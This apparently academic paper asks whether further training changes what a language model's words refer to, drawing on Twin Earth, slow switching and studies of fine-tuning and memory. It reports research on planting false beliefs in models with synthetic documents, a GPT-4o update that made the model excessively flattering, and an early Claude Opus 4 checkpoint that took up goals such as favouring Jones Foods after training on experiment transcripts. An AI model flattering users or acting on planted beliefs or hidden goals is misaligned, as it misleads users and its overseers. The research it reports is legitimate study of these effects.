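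For names, Cappelen and Dever adapt Evans's dominant-source theory, which he illustrated with a youth nicknamed Turnip who leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers take him for Turnip. At first they are wrong, but as the newcomer becomes the source of most of their information about "Turnip", the name comes to refer to him. Cappelen and Dever think that adding data to an AI system could shift a name's reference in the same way. They think the reference could also shift without new data, because which source counts as dominant depends partly on what interpreters care about.

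Cappelen and Dever also describe a program that learns to detect cancer and then keeps adjusting its categories as new cases come in. Eventually it disagrees with many of its original labels. It may have become better than doctors at detecting cancer, it may now track some other condition that is medically more important, or it may track nothing of interest. They say that no simple application of Kripke's theory will settle whether its output is still about cancer. They find it plausible that the answer depends on decisions that speakers have yet to make.

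It isn't obvious how the story about labels applies to "water" in a language model, because nobody labels samples of water during pre-training. The idea of a dominant source fits better. "Water" would change its reference if twater became the source of most of the important information connected with the word, or if interpreters began to give more weight to the information that comes from twater.

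However, the fact that people can learn something from an utterance may not show that it has meaning. Lederman and Mahowald imagine a frog that croaks only on nights before rain, and whose croak sounds like "rain". English speakers could learn about the weather from the croak, even though the frog isn't speaking English.

### Whether words need intentions behind them

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, accept externalism but deny that it shows models' outputs to be meaningful. Suppose Sita sees something in the distance and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." If she thinks it is an animal but it is a baseball bat, she has said something false, even if everyone around her can see the baseball bat and thinks she means that. So her intention helps determine what her word means. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the same is true of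 unambiguous words, because speakers' intentions also determine which language's conventions apply, such as the British convention that a "boot" can be part of a car or the Canadian one that it is only footwear.

The intentions they require are modest. It is enough that a thought involving Sita's concept of the animal explains why she says "bat", and she need not think about language at all. They argue that models lack even this, because software first breaks text into pieces that need not be meaningful units, and training then rewards only predicting further pieces. "Bat" also gets the same numerical code whichever kind of bat the text is about. They conclude that a model's output means no more than the ants' trail. Readers treat the output as if a competent speaker had written it, and often learn something by doing so.

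They raise a related objection to Cappelen and Dever. Millions of people are called Muhammad. If the boxer Muhammad Ali is the dominant source of the name in the training text, a model's message giving another Muhammad his credit score would be about Ali.

The argument about "bat" is weaker than it looks because the code is the same only when the word enters the model. The internal activations computed from it depend on the surrounding words, so they can differ between a sentence about caves and one about baseball. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, Rhee (2026) emphasizes this kind of context-sensitive computation and notes that models can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can still deny that any of these activations is a concept of a bat, but then they need an argument about what internal states represent, not just the fact that "bat" has a single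 code.

If they are right, "water" in the model's output refers to nothing, so retraining cannot change what it refers to. Only the meaning that readers give the word could change. A model that had the right sort of intentions would be in much the same position as Sally, and a switch would require a change in the concept that explains its use of the word.

### Borrowed meaning and new names

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, first defend a view between these extremes. On this view, models are like photocopiers or libraries in that they have no beliefs or intentions, but their output is meaningful because it derives from meaningful human text. For example, if the wind blows a page about Shakespeare into a faulty photocopier, the name on the copy still refers to the poet, although nobody meant to make a copy.

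Unlike a photocopier, a model often produces sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald contrast it with a program that copies single words at random from a collection of texts. Each copied word still refers to something, but if the program happened to print "Shakespeare was born in 1564", the sentence would be a meaningless fluke. A model's sentences are not flukes, because training makes their intelligibility depend on that of the training text, so a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

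Hattiangadi and Schoubye base an objection on English*, a language with the same grammar as English but very different meanings. Training a model on English* text identical to our own would produce the same weights and the same output. They infer that a model's output depends on statistical patterns and not on intelligibility. But people who speak English* can understand the text, so the example changes only what it means. An externalist can welcome it as a version of Twin Earth, in which two models are internally identical but their words refer to different things. A less exotic pair of models could be trained on textbooks from Earth and Twin Earth in 1750.

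Names that a model makes up are harder to explain. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure and invent a new name for that person, it produced a short biography of "Marion Starlight", who served on the Committee of Public Safety and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. The name seems to refer to Robespierre, but no text in the training data uses it for him. Lederman and Mahowald also imagine asking a model to draw a new picture out of typed characters, name its parts and describe it. Those names could not come from earlier texts about the picture, because the picture is new.

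Lederman and Mahowald consider which human intentions might make the new name refer. The intentions could come from the people who rate a model's answers during fine-tuning, but models without that training could probably do the task too. The developers' general purposes might be enough, but one team could build a model as a chatbot and another could build the same model only to measure how probable sentences are, and it would be odd if only the chatbot's words referred. The user might intend the new name to refer to whoever fits the biography, but the same prompt could have been generated at random. Lederman and Mahowald find an appeal to the reader most promising, though it must not imply that the frog's croak has meaning.

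They then consider interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if attributing them explains its behavior well. If this view is correct, models may have intentions and be able to introduce names as people do. Koch allows that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, but it is unclear how a model could do this without intending anything.

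"Water" is an old word, so the borrowing account can cover it without solving this problem. Its reference would change only if the output borrowed the word from texts about twater. Borrowing is easy to trace in the random program, which copies each word it prints from one place in one text. Training a modern model combines the effects of all its texts, so a given "water" may have no single original. If some texts were about water and others about twater, Lederman and Mahowald would need a further rule to determine which the output had borrowed from.

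### The meaning of output and the content of internal states

A photocopy of the letter Sally wrote on Earth about the taste of water would also be about water, but the photocopier would have no thoughts. So even if a model's output has meaning, its internal states may not.

Rhee reports that, on Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière's 2026 account, an internal state refers to something only if it meets two conditions. It must stand in the right causal and informational relations to that thing, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. Training could count as this kind of selection, and the account does not require a model to have senses. Further training would change what a state refers to only if it gave the state a new function connected with something else.

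In an earlier version of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière gave training on human feedback an important role in whether a model's words refer. Søgaard objects that two identical models could then differ in whether their words refer, if one had only pre-training and the other also had feedback that happened to leave its weights unchanged. Søgaard finds this absurd, particularly because developers constantly copy models. Externalists already believe that exact duplicates can have different thoughts, so the difference itself need not trouble them, but they do have to say what happens to meaning when someone copies a model. Cappelen and Dever ask whether a program trained in Oslo to recognize ducks would still be about ducks after someone emailed it to Austin. It seems natural to say that it would, since the copy inherits its abilities from the original.

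Søgaard thinks that both internal structure and outside causes matter, with structure more important for color words and outside causes for names. *On the referential capacity of language models* (Baggio and Murphy, 2024) gives an internalist reply to Mandelkern and Linzen. Søgaard groups Baggio and Murphy with those who hold that models capture relations between expressions but not reference to the world. On a purely internalist view of this sort, "water" changes its meaning only if its relations to other words change, so replacing English text with identical text in English* would make no difference.

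Some slow-switching problems arise even if only a model's output has meaning. One checkpoint's note might use "water" for one liquid, and a later checkpoint's output might use it for another. A reader who combined the two could draw a false conclusion, as Suzy did about billions. But Burge's self-verifying judgments contain the thoughts they are about, so a model could make one only if its internal states had content. Its internal states would also need content for it to remember an earlier thought, commit a fallacy in its own reasoning, or fail to notice that its concepts had changed.

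| View | What would have to change for "water" in the output to refer to something else |
|---|---|
| Mandelkern and Linzen | The community to which the model belongs, or the history of that community's word |
| Koch | The chain of use from which training passes on the word |
| *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* | What the designers built the system to do |
| Cappelen and Dever | What training anchors the word to, the dominant source of its information, or interpreters' interests |
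| Lederman and Mahowald, on borrowed meaning | The human texts from which the output borrows the word |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière | The information that internal states have the function of carrying |
| Ostertag | More than the word's history, since history does not generally ground reference |
| Hattiangadi and Schoubye | Nothing could change it, because the output does not refer; readers could only interpret it differently |
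| Internalism | The word has no outside reference to change; its meaning depends on its relations to other words |

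## Whether further training changes what a model's terms mean

Suppose that "water" in a model's output refers to water, and that the model's developers then train it further on a year's worth of new web pages. This changes the model's weights, but does it also change what "water" refers to? Philosophers have asked a similar question about travellers like Sally. No published work seems to have applied slow switching to retrained models, so the comparison is a new argument, and it has to allow for the differences between retraining a program and moving a person.

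### Belief, representation and reference

Further training can change what a model believes, how it represents a concept internally, and what the concept refers to. A model's beliefs, in a loose sense, are its stable answers to questions and the choices that go with them. Its representation of a concept is the pattern of activations it computes when the concept comes up. A concept refers to the thing in the world that it is about.

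AI researchers and philosophers often use "representation" differently. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, explains that researchers usually call a pattern of activation a representation because of what it does inside the network. Philosophers of science usually mean that something stands in the right relation, such as similarity or correspondence, to a target outside itself. Evidence about activations is evidence about representation in the researchers' sense, and it may leave open what the activations are about.

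A model's beliefs can change while its words keep referring to the same things. Burge's patient gave up his belief that he had arthritis in his thigh, but he continued to think about arthritis. If developers fine-tune a model until it asserts that water boils at 90 degrees at sea level, it has acquired a false belief about water, and the belief is false because "water" still refers to water.

A model's representation of water can change while its answers stay the same. The order of the artificial neurons in a network's layer is arbitrary, so if an engineer swapped two of them along with their connections, the model would produce the same output for every input, but its list of activations for "water" would be different. Training never produces such an exact swap, but it can shift the activations for one concept as a side effect of teaching the model about another.

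Externalists think reference can also change by itself, while the model's answers and activations stay the same. (They would add that a belief about twater is a different belief from one about water, even if a model expresses both in the same words. In the loose sense of "belief" used here, the model's beliefs haven't changed.) The clearest example is a version of Twin Earth.

### Two corpora that match letter for letter

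Developers on Earth train a model on text from Earth, and someone copies the checkpoint. One copy stays on Earth and is trained further on a new corpus about rivers, cooking and rain. The other goes to Twin Earth and is trained further on a corpus that people there wrote about twater. By coincidence, the two corpora are identical letter for letter. None of the training text, including the original Earth text, describes what water or twater is made of.

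A training algorithm computes each update from the current weights, the next batch of text and some settings, such as how large a step to take:

*new weights = U(old weights, text, settings)*

Both copies start with the same weights and train on the same letters in the same order, with the same settings, so each update changes their weights in the same way and they finish with identical weights. (This assumes that rounding, which sometimes differs between runs, is the same for both.) They therefore compute the same activations and give the same answers for any prompt. If "water" now refers to twater in one copy's output and to water in the other's, the difference lies entirely outside the weights.

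In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), David Chalmers describes a close precedent. Two physically identical thinkers, one on Earth and one on Twin Earth, have no senses and deal with the world only through language. The first refers to H2O and the second to XYZ because they belong to different linguistic communities. If language models can refer at all, Chalmers sees no obvious reason why what they refer to could not depend on their environment in the same way.

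Chalmers's thinkers are like Oscar and Twin Oscar, who each stay on their own planet. The copy on Twin Earth is more like Sally, because it has a history on both planets. An externalist who agrees that the two copies could come to differ still has to say how much text about twater that would take, and whether the copy on Twin Earth would lose its old concept or keep it alongside the new one.

Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, give a reason to think that a difference in reference can matter even if it makes no difference to anything the copies do. They argue that similar internal encodings do not determine what two models represent, drawing on a problem Fodor raised about correlation. Suppose an inner state occurs when someone sees a dog, but also when she sees a horse in poor light. We cannot tell from the correlation alone whether the state represents dogs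 or dogs-and-badly-lit-horses. Similarly, the activations for "water" fit text about either liquid equally well. Cappelen and Dever also deny that a symbol's role in a network's calculations determines what it refers to.

Landau and Keren think that a theory of content should take into account a state's function in the larger system, including how other parts of the system use it. Function alone doesn't distinguish the two copies, since every part of one works just like the corresponding part of the other. They differ only in how their states acquired those functions. An internalist can say that the copies' words mean the same thing, and the example does not prove her wrong.

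### Ordinary updates and frozen models

In ordinary fine-tuning, the new text differs from the old, and the weights change to reflect the difference. If developers train one copy of a model on British recipes and another on American ones, the copies will give different advice about chicory. But nearly every update changes the weights, including one that only teaches the model about a new dam, so a change in the weights is poor evidence of a change in reference.

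In the reverse case, a frozen model's weights stay the same while its users' language changes. Suppose developers had trained a model on British newspapers published up to 1970, and people in Britain had still been using it in 1990. By then, its users would have meant a thousand million by "billion". On Koch's account, the word in the model's output would still have referred to a million million, because training had passed on that use. If the word's reference depended instead on what present users mean, it would have changed without any change to the model.

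Ellen, by contrast, kept reading newspapers and would have accepted correction. A frozen model can use a correction only while it remains in the context window, so the correction has no effect on later conversations unless it is given again. It seems an exaggeration to say that such a model defers to its users, though they would naturally take its "billion" in their own sense.

### A worked example

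Suppose "billion" occurs 1,000,000 times in a model's pre-training text, always meaning a million million, and another 200,000 times in its continued pre-training text, always meaning a thousand million. The model's present users all use the word to mean a thousand million. What does "billion" refer to in the model's output?

If we apply a dominant-source theory like Evans's and measure information by counting occurrences, "billion" still refers to a million million, because the new sense accounts for only 200,000 of the 1,200,000 occurrences, or one sixth. Five updates of this size would make the two senses equally common, and the sixth would make the new one dominant, even if nothing unusual happened in the weights during that update.

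Counting occurrences is a crude measure, however, because one article that explains both senses may supply more information than a thousand passing mentions. Developers also sometimes train a model on the same text repeatedly. Six passes over the new text would expose the model to the new sense 1,200,000 times, but the last five would contain no new information.

A theory on which the latest training determines meaning gives the opposite answer, because every recent occurrence has the new sense. Fred Dretske's theory of representation is roughly of this kind. As Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) explain it in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, a mental state represents what it carries information about at the end of its learning period. The paper applies theories of representation to a model's activations rather than its weights. If continued pre-training is part of the learning period, and the activations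 for "billion" now mainly carry information about the smaller number, then they represent the smaller number.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) treats human feedback as important, which is another reason to think that late training matters. On its account, a fairly small amount of feedback from people who use "billion" to mean a thousand million might outweigh the million earlier occurrences of the word.

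But the latest training often includes old text. Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025), in *TiC-LM*, updated models on 114 monthly collections of web pages, dating from May 2013 to July 2024. Models that saw only new text became much worse at predicting older text. Mixing old text back in, called replay, largely prevented this. With replay, models with three billion parameters did about as well on general web text as models retrained from scratch every two years, and used 2.6 times less computation.

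In one version of replay, half of each month's training text was old. If the developers in the example did the same, the latest training might contain 200,000 uses of the term in each sense, and a theory on which only the latest training determines meaning would not settle which sense the term has. If meaning is instead determined by deference to present users, the term has the new sense in every version of the example, including one with no further training.

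| Version of the example | Dominant source | Latest training | Present users |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | Million million | Million million | Thousand million |
| 200,000 new occurrences | Million million | Thousand million | Thousand million |
| The same, with 200,000 old occurrences replayed | Million million | No clear answer | Thousand million |
| 1,200,000 new occurrences | Thousand million | Thousand million | Thousand million |

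These verdicts assume that "billion" has a single meaning throughout the model's output, but the addition reading suggests that it may have two. A word's activations depend on the words around it, so a model might use the old sense when it continues a British article from 1955 and the new one when it discusses this year's budget.

The order of training leaves a trace inside a model, so letting it determine what a word refers to may be less arbitrary than it seems. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a small model, Llama-3.2-1B, in six stages on questions and answers about famous people, replacing each name with an invented one so that pre-training would give no clues. A simple classifier that used only the model's activations could then distinguish names in the first stage from names in the last with over 90 percent accuracy, including names the classifier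 had not seen before.

Retraining the model on an earlier set of names moved its activations to the "most recent" end of the scale. Training on one set for fifteen passes instead of five had a similar effect. So the trace seems to reflect both how recent the training was and how much there was, which the latest-training and dominant-source theories treat separately. The experiment shows a difference in representation, but each invented name stood for only one person, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a familiar word acquires a second meaning.

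### Training that changes beliefs

Researchers have good evidence that further training can change what models believe. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ten open models with 1.7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They wrote brief reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, from the point of view of someone who believed, for example, that he was incapable or unlovable. Words naming the belief appeared in at most 1.2 percent of the reactions.

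The researchers then tested each model on situations with six replies, each matching a different belief. The tests covered matters that the training had not, such as how the person explains events and what he remembers. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7 percent of the time on average, the rate expected by chance. Training on that belief raised the figure by 14 to 24 percentage points. Fine-tuning on neutral reactions did not have this effect.

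The training also affected unrelated tasks. On factual questions they had answered correctly, models trained on the reactions of someone who thinks he is incapable were three to six times as likely to say "I don't know" as models trained on the opposite belief. This is a change of belief. There is no reason to think that "incapable" came to refer to anything new, and the results make sense because the word kept its meaning. It is less clear that the belief was only about the self, because the models' judgments about other people shifted by similar amounts.

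Other researchers have trained models to accept false facts by fine-tuning them on synthetic documents, such as articles and textbook passages, that another model writes as if the facts were true. According to *Believe It or Not* (2025), the method works best when the documents agree with each other and clearly reinforce the claim. Their realism and the credibility of their sources matter much less.

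That last finding is relevant to deference. Burge's patient deferred to his doctor because he recognized the doctor as an authority. If training text affects a model mainly by being consistent, we should be cautious about saying that the model relies on experts in the same way. But the experiments were about beliefs, and the reference of a model's words might still come from how experts use them, even if the model gives no special weight to what experts say.

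*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compares this method with stating the false fact in the prompt. The researchers trained 25 models, each on 10,000 documents about a single fact. They also trained a model to treat facts in its prompt as true, which worked better than prompting an ordinary model. But when someone argued with this model over several turns, it gave up its beliefs more easily than the models trained on documents did.

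It can be hard to tell a new belief from a new concept. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* reports fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on 6,903 synthetic documents that supported a claim that certain beings have self-aware agency and ought to count as moral persons. The model came to hold the claim quite deeply. We could say that it had acquired a new belief about those beings, or that it now used "person" for a wider class of things, as people in Burge's imagined community use "arthritis". The model's answers could be the same on either description, but the first is more natural because the documents argued for a claim about persons and did not come from a community that uses the word differently.

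A model's stated beliefs can also change without further training. In Geng, Chen and colleagues' *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025), pairs of models debated moral dilemmas and whether to comply with unsafe requests. After ten rounds, GPT-5's stated beliefs had shifted in 54.7 percent of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9 percent. Models also read up to 80,000 words on political subjects, which shifted Grok 4's stated beliefs in 27.2 percent of cases. When GPT-5 did its own research, its stated beliefs shifted in only 1.7 percent of cases.

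The weights didn't change, so these shifts lasted only while the text was in the context window. This makes them more like a quick switch, which can change many of a visitor's beliefs but not her concepts.

### Comparing features before and after training

Researchers often study changes in representation with a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks down a model's activations into a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They can often label a feature by looking at which words or passages activate it most strongly.

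If researchers keep the dictionary fixed while the model changes, they can see how the model's use of each feature changes. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) defines a feature's drift as its average activation after training minus its average before, over the same set of examples. Drift can help show whether training has amplified features for formatting, such as line breaks, or features for the content of a problem. If a feature for water had a drift of +0.2, the model would be activating it more strongly on average than before, but drift would not measure whether the feature had come to be about a different liquid.

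*A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used a fixed dictionary to study a small Gemma model before and after fine-tuning on four different tasks. Because the dictionary stayed the same, the paper correctly attributes any change in the features to the model, but the size of that change can be misleading. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and found that the old dictionary then described its activations worse than a row of zeros would have. The overlap in features fell by about 80 percent, which the paper describes as the erasure of semantic concepts.

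*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) suggests that when an old dictionary no longer fits a retrained model, the model may still have its concepts but encode them differently. The researchers retrained models from two families on the models' own output for five generations. The original dictionaries fitted each generation worse than the one before, but adjusting them recovered most of the lost fit. In one family, the information needed for various tasks was still there but had spread across more features. The researchers trained only one series of models from each starting point, so another series might have turned out differently.

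Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026), in *Capsule Lens*, tracked individual concepts by treating a model's activations for each concept as arrows and fitting a cone around them. The cone's axis is the average direction of the arrows, and its span is the distance from the axis to the farthest arrow. They measured both in cosine distance, which is 0 for arrows pointing the same way and 1 for arrows at right angles.

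Training a model from scratch for image-text matching moved its cones and changed their shape throughout the network. Later training had smaller effects. After reinforcement learning on questions about images, the axes moved by about 0.026, or 13 degrees, in the final layer and hardly at all in earlier layers. In another experiment, a small language model's accuracy on new arithmetic problems rose from 51.2 to 53.6 percent after training on 500 of them. Most concepts barely changed, but in one late layer the span for "minute" fell from 0.711 to 0.594, which means the angle to the most distant arrow fell from about 73 degrees to 66.

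This is a change in representation, and it would be odd to say that "minute" no longer referred to sixty seconds. The change may not even be large, because the span depends on a single arrow and one unusual sentence can affect it a good deal.

Some researchers use crosscoders, which fit a single dictionary to two models at once. As *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) explains, a crosscoder can potentially sort features into those that both models have, those that only the original has and those that fine-tuning has added. The copies trained on Earth and Twin Earth have the same activations for every input, so a crosscoder would sort all their features into the shared group.

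### Models trained on dated text

The text that developers collect from the web changes steadily. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) compared web text from different years with text from 2013 in vocabulary, grammar, topics and other measures, and found that the difference grew almost every year. Some of the difference came from changes in which pages the collections covered, and topics can change without any word changing its meaning. Still, a developer who retrains a model on recent pages gives it somewhat different English each time.

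Fittschen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Language Models for Diachronic Linguistic Change Discovery*, tested whether training on old text removes later senses of words. They divided books published between 1750 and 1940 into five periods and took 10 million tokens (words or parts of words) from each. For each period, they trained small models from scratch and also fine-tuned a much larger modern model, Llama-3-8B. They then asked the models to complete sentences that illustrate word senses from the Oxford English Dictionary.

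The models trained from scratch mostly failed to predict word senses that appeared after their period, but the fine-tuned models often succeeded. When "pound" was the missing word in a sentence about a car, the Llama model fine-tuned on text from 1750 to 1820 ranked it first, while the model trained only on that text gave it a very low probability. The fine-tuned model had evidently kept a sense it learned from modern text. This looks more like adding senses than replacing them, though the test covers only which uses of a word a model can predict, and what the word refers to may change differently. The amount of old text was also tiny compared with Llama's original training data, so the fine-tuning was closer to a short visit to Twin Earth than to years of living there.

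Further training can also change one sign of a concept and leave another unchanged. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) estimated in two ways what year a model takes it to be. The researchers asked the model directly, and they gave it phrases like "In 2021 there" to see whether it continued with a past-tense verb or a present or future one. The year at which the model stops preferring "was" shows roughly where it places the present.

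In a small model called OLMo2-1B, the year implied by the verbs moved from 2021 to 2023 between two stages of pre-training. Later changes had less effect on the verbs. The researchers fine-tuned a version of the model to use the year given in its prompt and tried 351 years. Its stated year matched the prompt 94.6 percent of the time, but its verbs did so only 1.7 percent of the time. The researchers also fine-tuned the model on text in which they had moved every date by the same number of years. After a shift of 200 years, the model gave the year as 2223, but its verbs still implied 2022.

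These are changes in belief, not in what "the current year" means. The phrase refers to a new year every January because its meaning stays the same, and this happens whether or not anyone retrains the model. The researchers also found that the model computes the two years by different internal routes. If "billion" behaved in the same way, a retrained model might define it as a thousand million but still discuss national debts as if it were a million million. It would then be hard to say which use showed what the word referred to, or whether the switch was complete.

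### How often deployed models change

Some companies update their models far more often than people move between countries. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company Cursor updates Composer, its coding model. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the model, turns users' reactions into rewards and adjusts all the weights accordingly. It then tests the new checkpoint and can release it about five hours after the process began. At that pace, Cursor would update the model about 1,750 times a year.

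Most updates probably change the reference of few words, if any, so frequent updates need not mean frequent slow switches. Cursor's rewards, for example, reflect signals such as whether users keep the model's edits or send an annoyed reply. Training on these rewards can improve the model's code without connecting its words to anything new. Continued pre-training on text from another community is much more likely to cause a switch, but only in words like "chicory" that the community uses differently.

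Time is also a poor measure of how slowly a model switches. Sally needs a long stay on Twin Earth because she has only a few conversations and glasses of twater each day. A model can go through more text in an afternoon than a person could read in ten years, so its switch depends on how much text it learns from and where that text comes from.

Frequent updates are a particular problem for Dretske's theory. If a state's content depends on the end of a learning period, we need to know when the period ends, and a model that changes every few hours may never finish one. We could count each update as a separate period, but then a word's reference might depend on a few hours of text in which the word hardly appeared.

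Developers do not always foresee what an update will do. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) mentions an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and suggests that comparing the updated model's features with those of the earlier version could have revealed the problem before release. People noticed that change in behavior, but a change in what one word refers to might not affect behavior enough for anyone to notice.

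In the process that Jackson and colleagues describe, no one tells the model that its weights have changed. A developer could do so in the prompt, and a model might also learn about its own releases from later training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues note that some developers already include the date in the prompt. A model might infer from the date that the world had changed since its training, much as Sally could use a calendar to work out how long she had been away from a place if she knew that she had left it. The model could not learn from the date whether its developers had retrained it in the meantime, or which of its words the new training text used differently.

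## Records and reasoning that cross from one training stage to the next

When developers update a model, the new checkpoint often has to continue the old one's work. It may inherit the old checkpoint's project notes or take over a conversation that started before the update. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a model's memory as a persistent state, written during training or use, that later affects the model's output systematically. The weights count as memory under this definition, and a file of notes seems to count too. But the definition does not require a record to mean the same thing to its reader as it did to its writer.

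Suppose that an earlier checkpoint used "billion" for a million million and once thought, in the middle of some work, that a debt was two billion. Developers then trained it further on text that uses the word for a thousand million. We can apply Boghossian's memory argument to the two checkpoints:

1. If the later checkpoint has forgotten nothing, it knows whatever the earlier one knew.
2. The later checkpoint has forgotten nothing.
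3. The later checkpoint does not know that the earlier one was thinking of a debt of 2 × 10^12.
4. So the earlier checkpoint did not know this either.

The argument has a subject only if models have thoughts and can know what they are thinking, so let us assume that they can.

### Information in the weights

Running a model normally leaves its weights unchanged, so the earlier checkpoint's thought about the debt left no trace in them, and the later checkpoint cannot remember it. If forgetting a thought requires having stored it, the later checkpoint has not forgotten the thought, and the first premise is false. If lacking a record counts as forgetting, the second premise is false. Boghossian's critics raised the same dilemma for his argument about Sally.

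General information is different, because the weights do carry it from one checkpoint to the next. Training on new text alone can destroy much of it, as the experiments with monthly web pages showed, but a belief can also survive a surprisingly rough transfer. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, moved beliefs between checkpoints by arithmetic. They took a model that had been through pre-training only and fine-tuned it on synthetic documents about things that do not exist. Then they added the resulting change in each weight to a later checkpoint of the same model:

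*new weights = later weights + (early weights after the documents − early weights before them)*

The later checkpoint of one model, Qwen3-14B, had never trained on the documents. On average, it put the probability that the invented things were real at 25 percent before the addition and 98 percent afterwards.

As a side effect, the transfer raised the model's probability that the Tyrell Corporation, a company in the film *Blade Runner*, is real from 3 to 18 percent, and that Harry Potter is real from 1 to 25 percent. Training the later checkpoint directly on the documents raised these probabilities further, to 53 and 55 percent. So even when a particular belief reaches a later checkpoint intact, related beliefs may not.

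### Notes and transcripts

In *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, Goyal and Ray (2026) tested how well one model can use another's notes. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used random codes as the answers so that no model could know them from training. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, each summarized the histories in notes. Each model then answered the questions using its own notes and, separately, the other model's.

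Qwen answered 47 percent of questions correctly from its own notes but only 34 percent from Llama's. Llama did better with Qwen's notes (48 percent) than with its own (38 percent). Goyal and Ray attributed about 80 percent of the shortfall in accuracy to information the writer had lost or left out. Rewriting the notes in the reader's style did not help. "Forgot nothing" is therefore a poor description of most notes. However, the two models came from different families, and a random code has no ordinary meaning that could shift, so the experiment did not test for the kind of loss Sally suffers.

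Both models did much better with a complete transcript, which omits nothing, and answered 71 and 91 percent of the questions correctly. If the developers keep every word the earlier checkpoint wrote, then nothing has been forgotten in Bernecker's narrow sense. But if the later checkpoint reads "billion" in a new sense, it has lost the earlier thought and so has forgotten in his wide sense. So the memory argument equivocates about forgetting here too.

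Like Sally's letter from Earth, the note keeps its meaning. If the earlier checkpoint's words meant anything, "two billion" still means 2 × 10^12, no matter who reads it. But the later checkpoint has to process the note with its own weights to use it, so it may interpret the words in its own sense. Sally would do the same if she read her old diary on Twin Earth.

The later checkpoint's meaning is harder to determine if it repeats the figure. Suppose it writes "The debt is still two billion", and its only source is the note. A follower of Burge could say that "billion" here takes its meaning from the note, as a pronoun takes its reference from an earlier phrase. This is plausible as long as the checkpoint only repeats the figure. Once it writes the figure out in digits or divides by it, it has to use a specific number, and that will be the one its own training has associated with the words.

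### Cached states

The key-value cache is probably the closest thing in a language model to preservative memory, which involves no rereading. As a model processes a text, it computes and stores sets of numbers for each word or piece of a word, then uses them to produce the rest of its output without processing the text again. Reusing a cache loses nothing if the weights and the preceding text stay the same. *KVShareArena* (2026) points out that this is not guaranteed if the weights change, even when the old and new caches have the same shape.

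Tao, Jin and Zhao (2026), in *Can KV Cache Be Reused Across Model Updates?*, gave updated models the caches their predecessors had computed. Each cached text was a long list of paired items, and the updated model had to return the partner of a given item. The researchers asked 192 questions at each of several lengths. They then counted how many questions the updated model answered correctly with its own cache but incorrectly with the old one.

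| Update | Correct answers lost with the old cache, at about 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash to Flash-1017 | 0.53% |
| GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 | 4.22% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash to Flash-0731 | 26.53% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B to Instruct-2507 | 78.30% |

An average can hide such losses. In the DeepSeek-V4-Flash update, the old cache made 13 of the 49 answers that the new model would have got right wrong, but corrected 24 that it would have got wrong. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) also found both gains and losses across five pairs of related checkpoints.

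When Tao and colleagues ran a version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash that had only been pre-trained, it restated the question instead of answering and scored zero. With the cache from the fully trained version, it answered 91 percent of the questions correctly on texts of about 2,000 tokens. The cache evidently carried the fully trained version's processing of the instruction to reply with only the answer, as well as the list.

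A cached state has the causal connection to an earlier state that Burge's account requires, and the later checkpoint does not have to reinterpret the original words. Finding the right item in a list shows that information has survived, but it does not show that a word has kept its reference. Suppose the earlier checkpoint had processed "two billion" as 2 × 10^12. Someone who thinks that a state's origin fixes its content will say that the cached state is still about that number. If content depends partly on how the rest of the system uses the state, as Landau and Keren think, the later checkpoint may have changed the content by using the state differently.

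The memory argument faces a problem whether or not the content survives. If it does, the later checkpoint may be able to know what the earlier one was thinking, and the third premise is doubtful. If it doesn't, something has been lost, at least in Bernecker's wide sense.

### Training data about an earlier model

A later model may also train on text about an earlier one. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reports a case in which this produced something like a false memory. About 150,000 transcripts from an experiment on earlier models had ended up in the pre-training data for Claude Opus 4. In the experiment, instructions to the models set up a fictional situation, including a chicken company called Jones Foods that was supposedly involved in their training. The transcripts in the data did not include these instructions.

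An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 then sometimes wrote as if it had received the instructions itself. When asked "How are you?" in a prompt that followed the experiment's format, it listed goals it needed to "remember", including putting Jones Foods' interests first. Anthropic largely removed the behavior by training the model to respond to such prompts the way a model unaffected by the transcripts had.

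The checkpoint had never been given the instructions, so it had not forgotten anything about Jones Foods. It was like someone who has read so much about another person's childhood that he seems to remember it. Even accurate training data would not turn this into memory, just as a person who learns from a biography what her grandmother thought in 1950 does not remember the thought.

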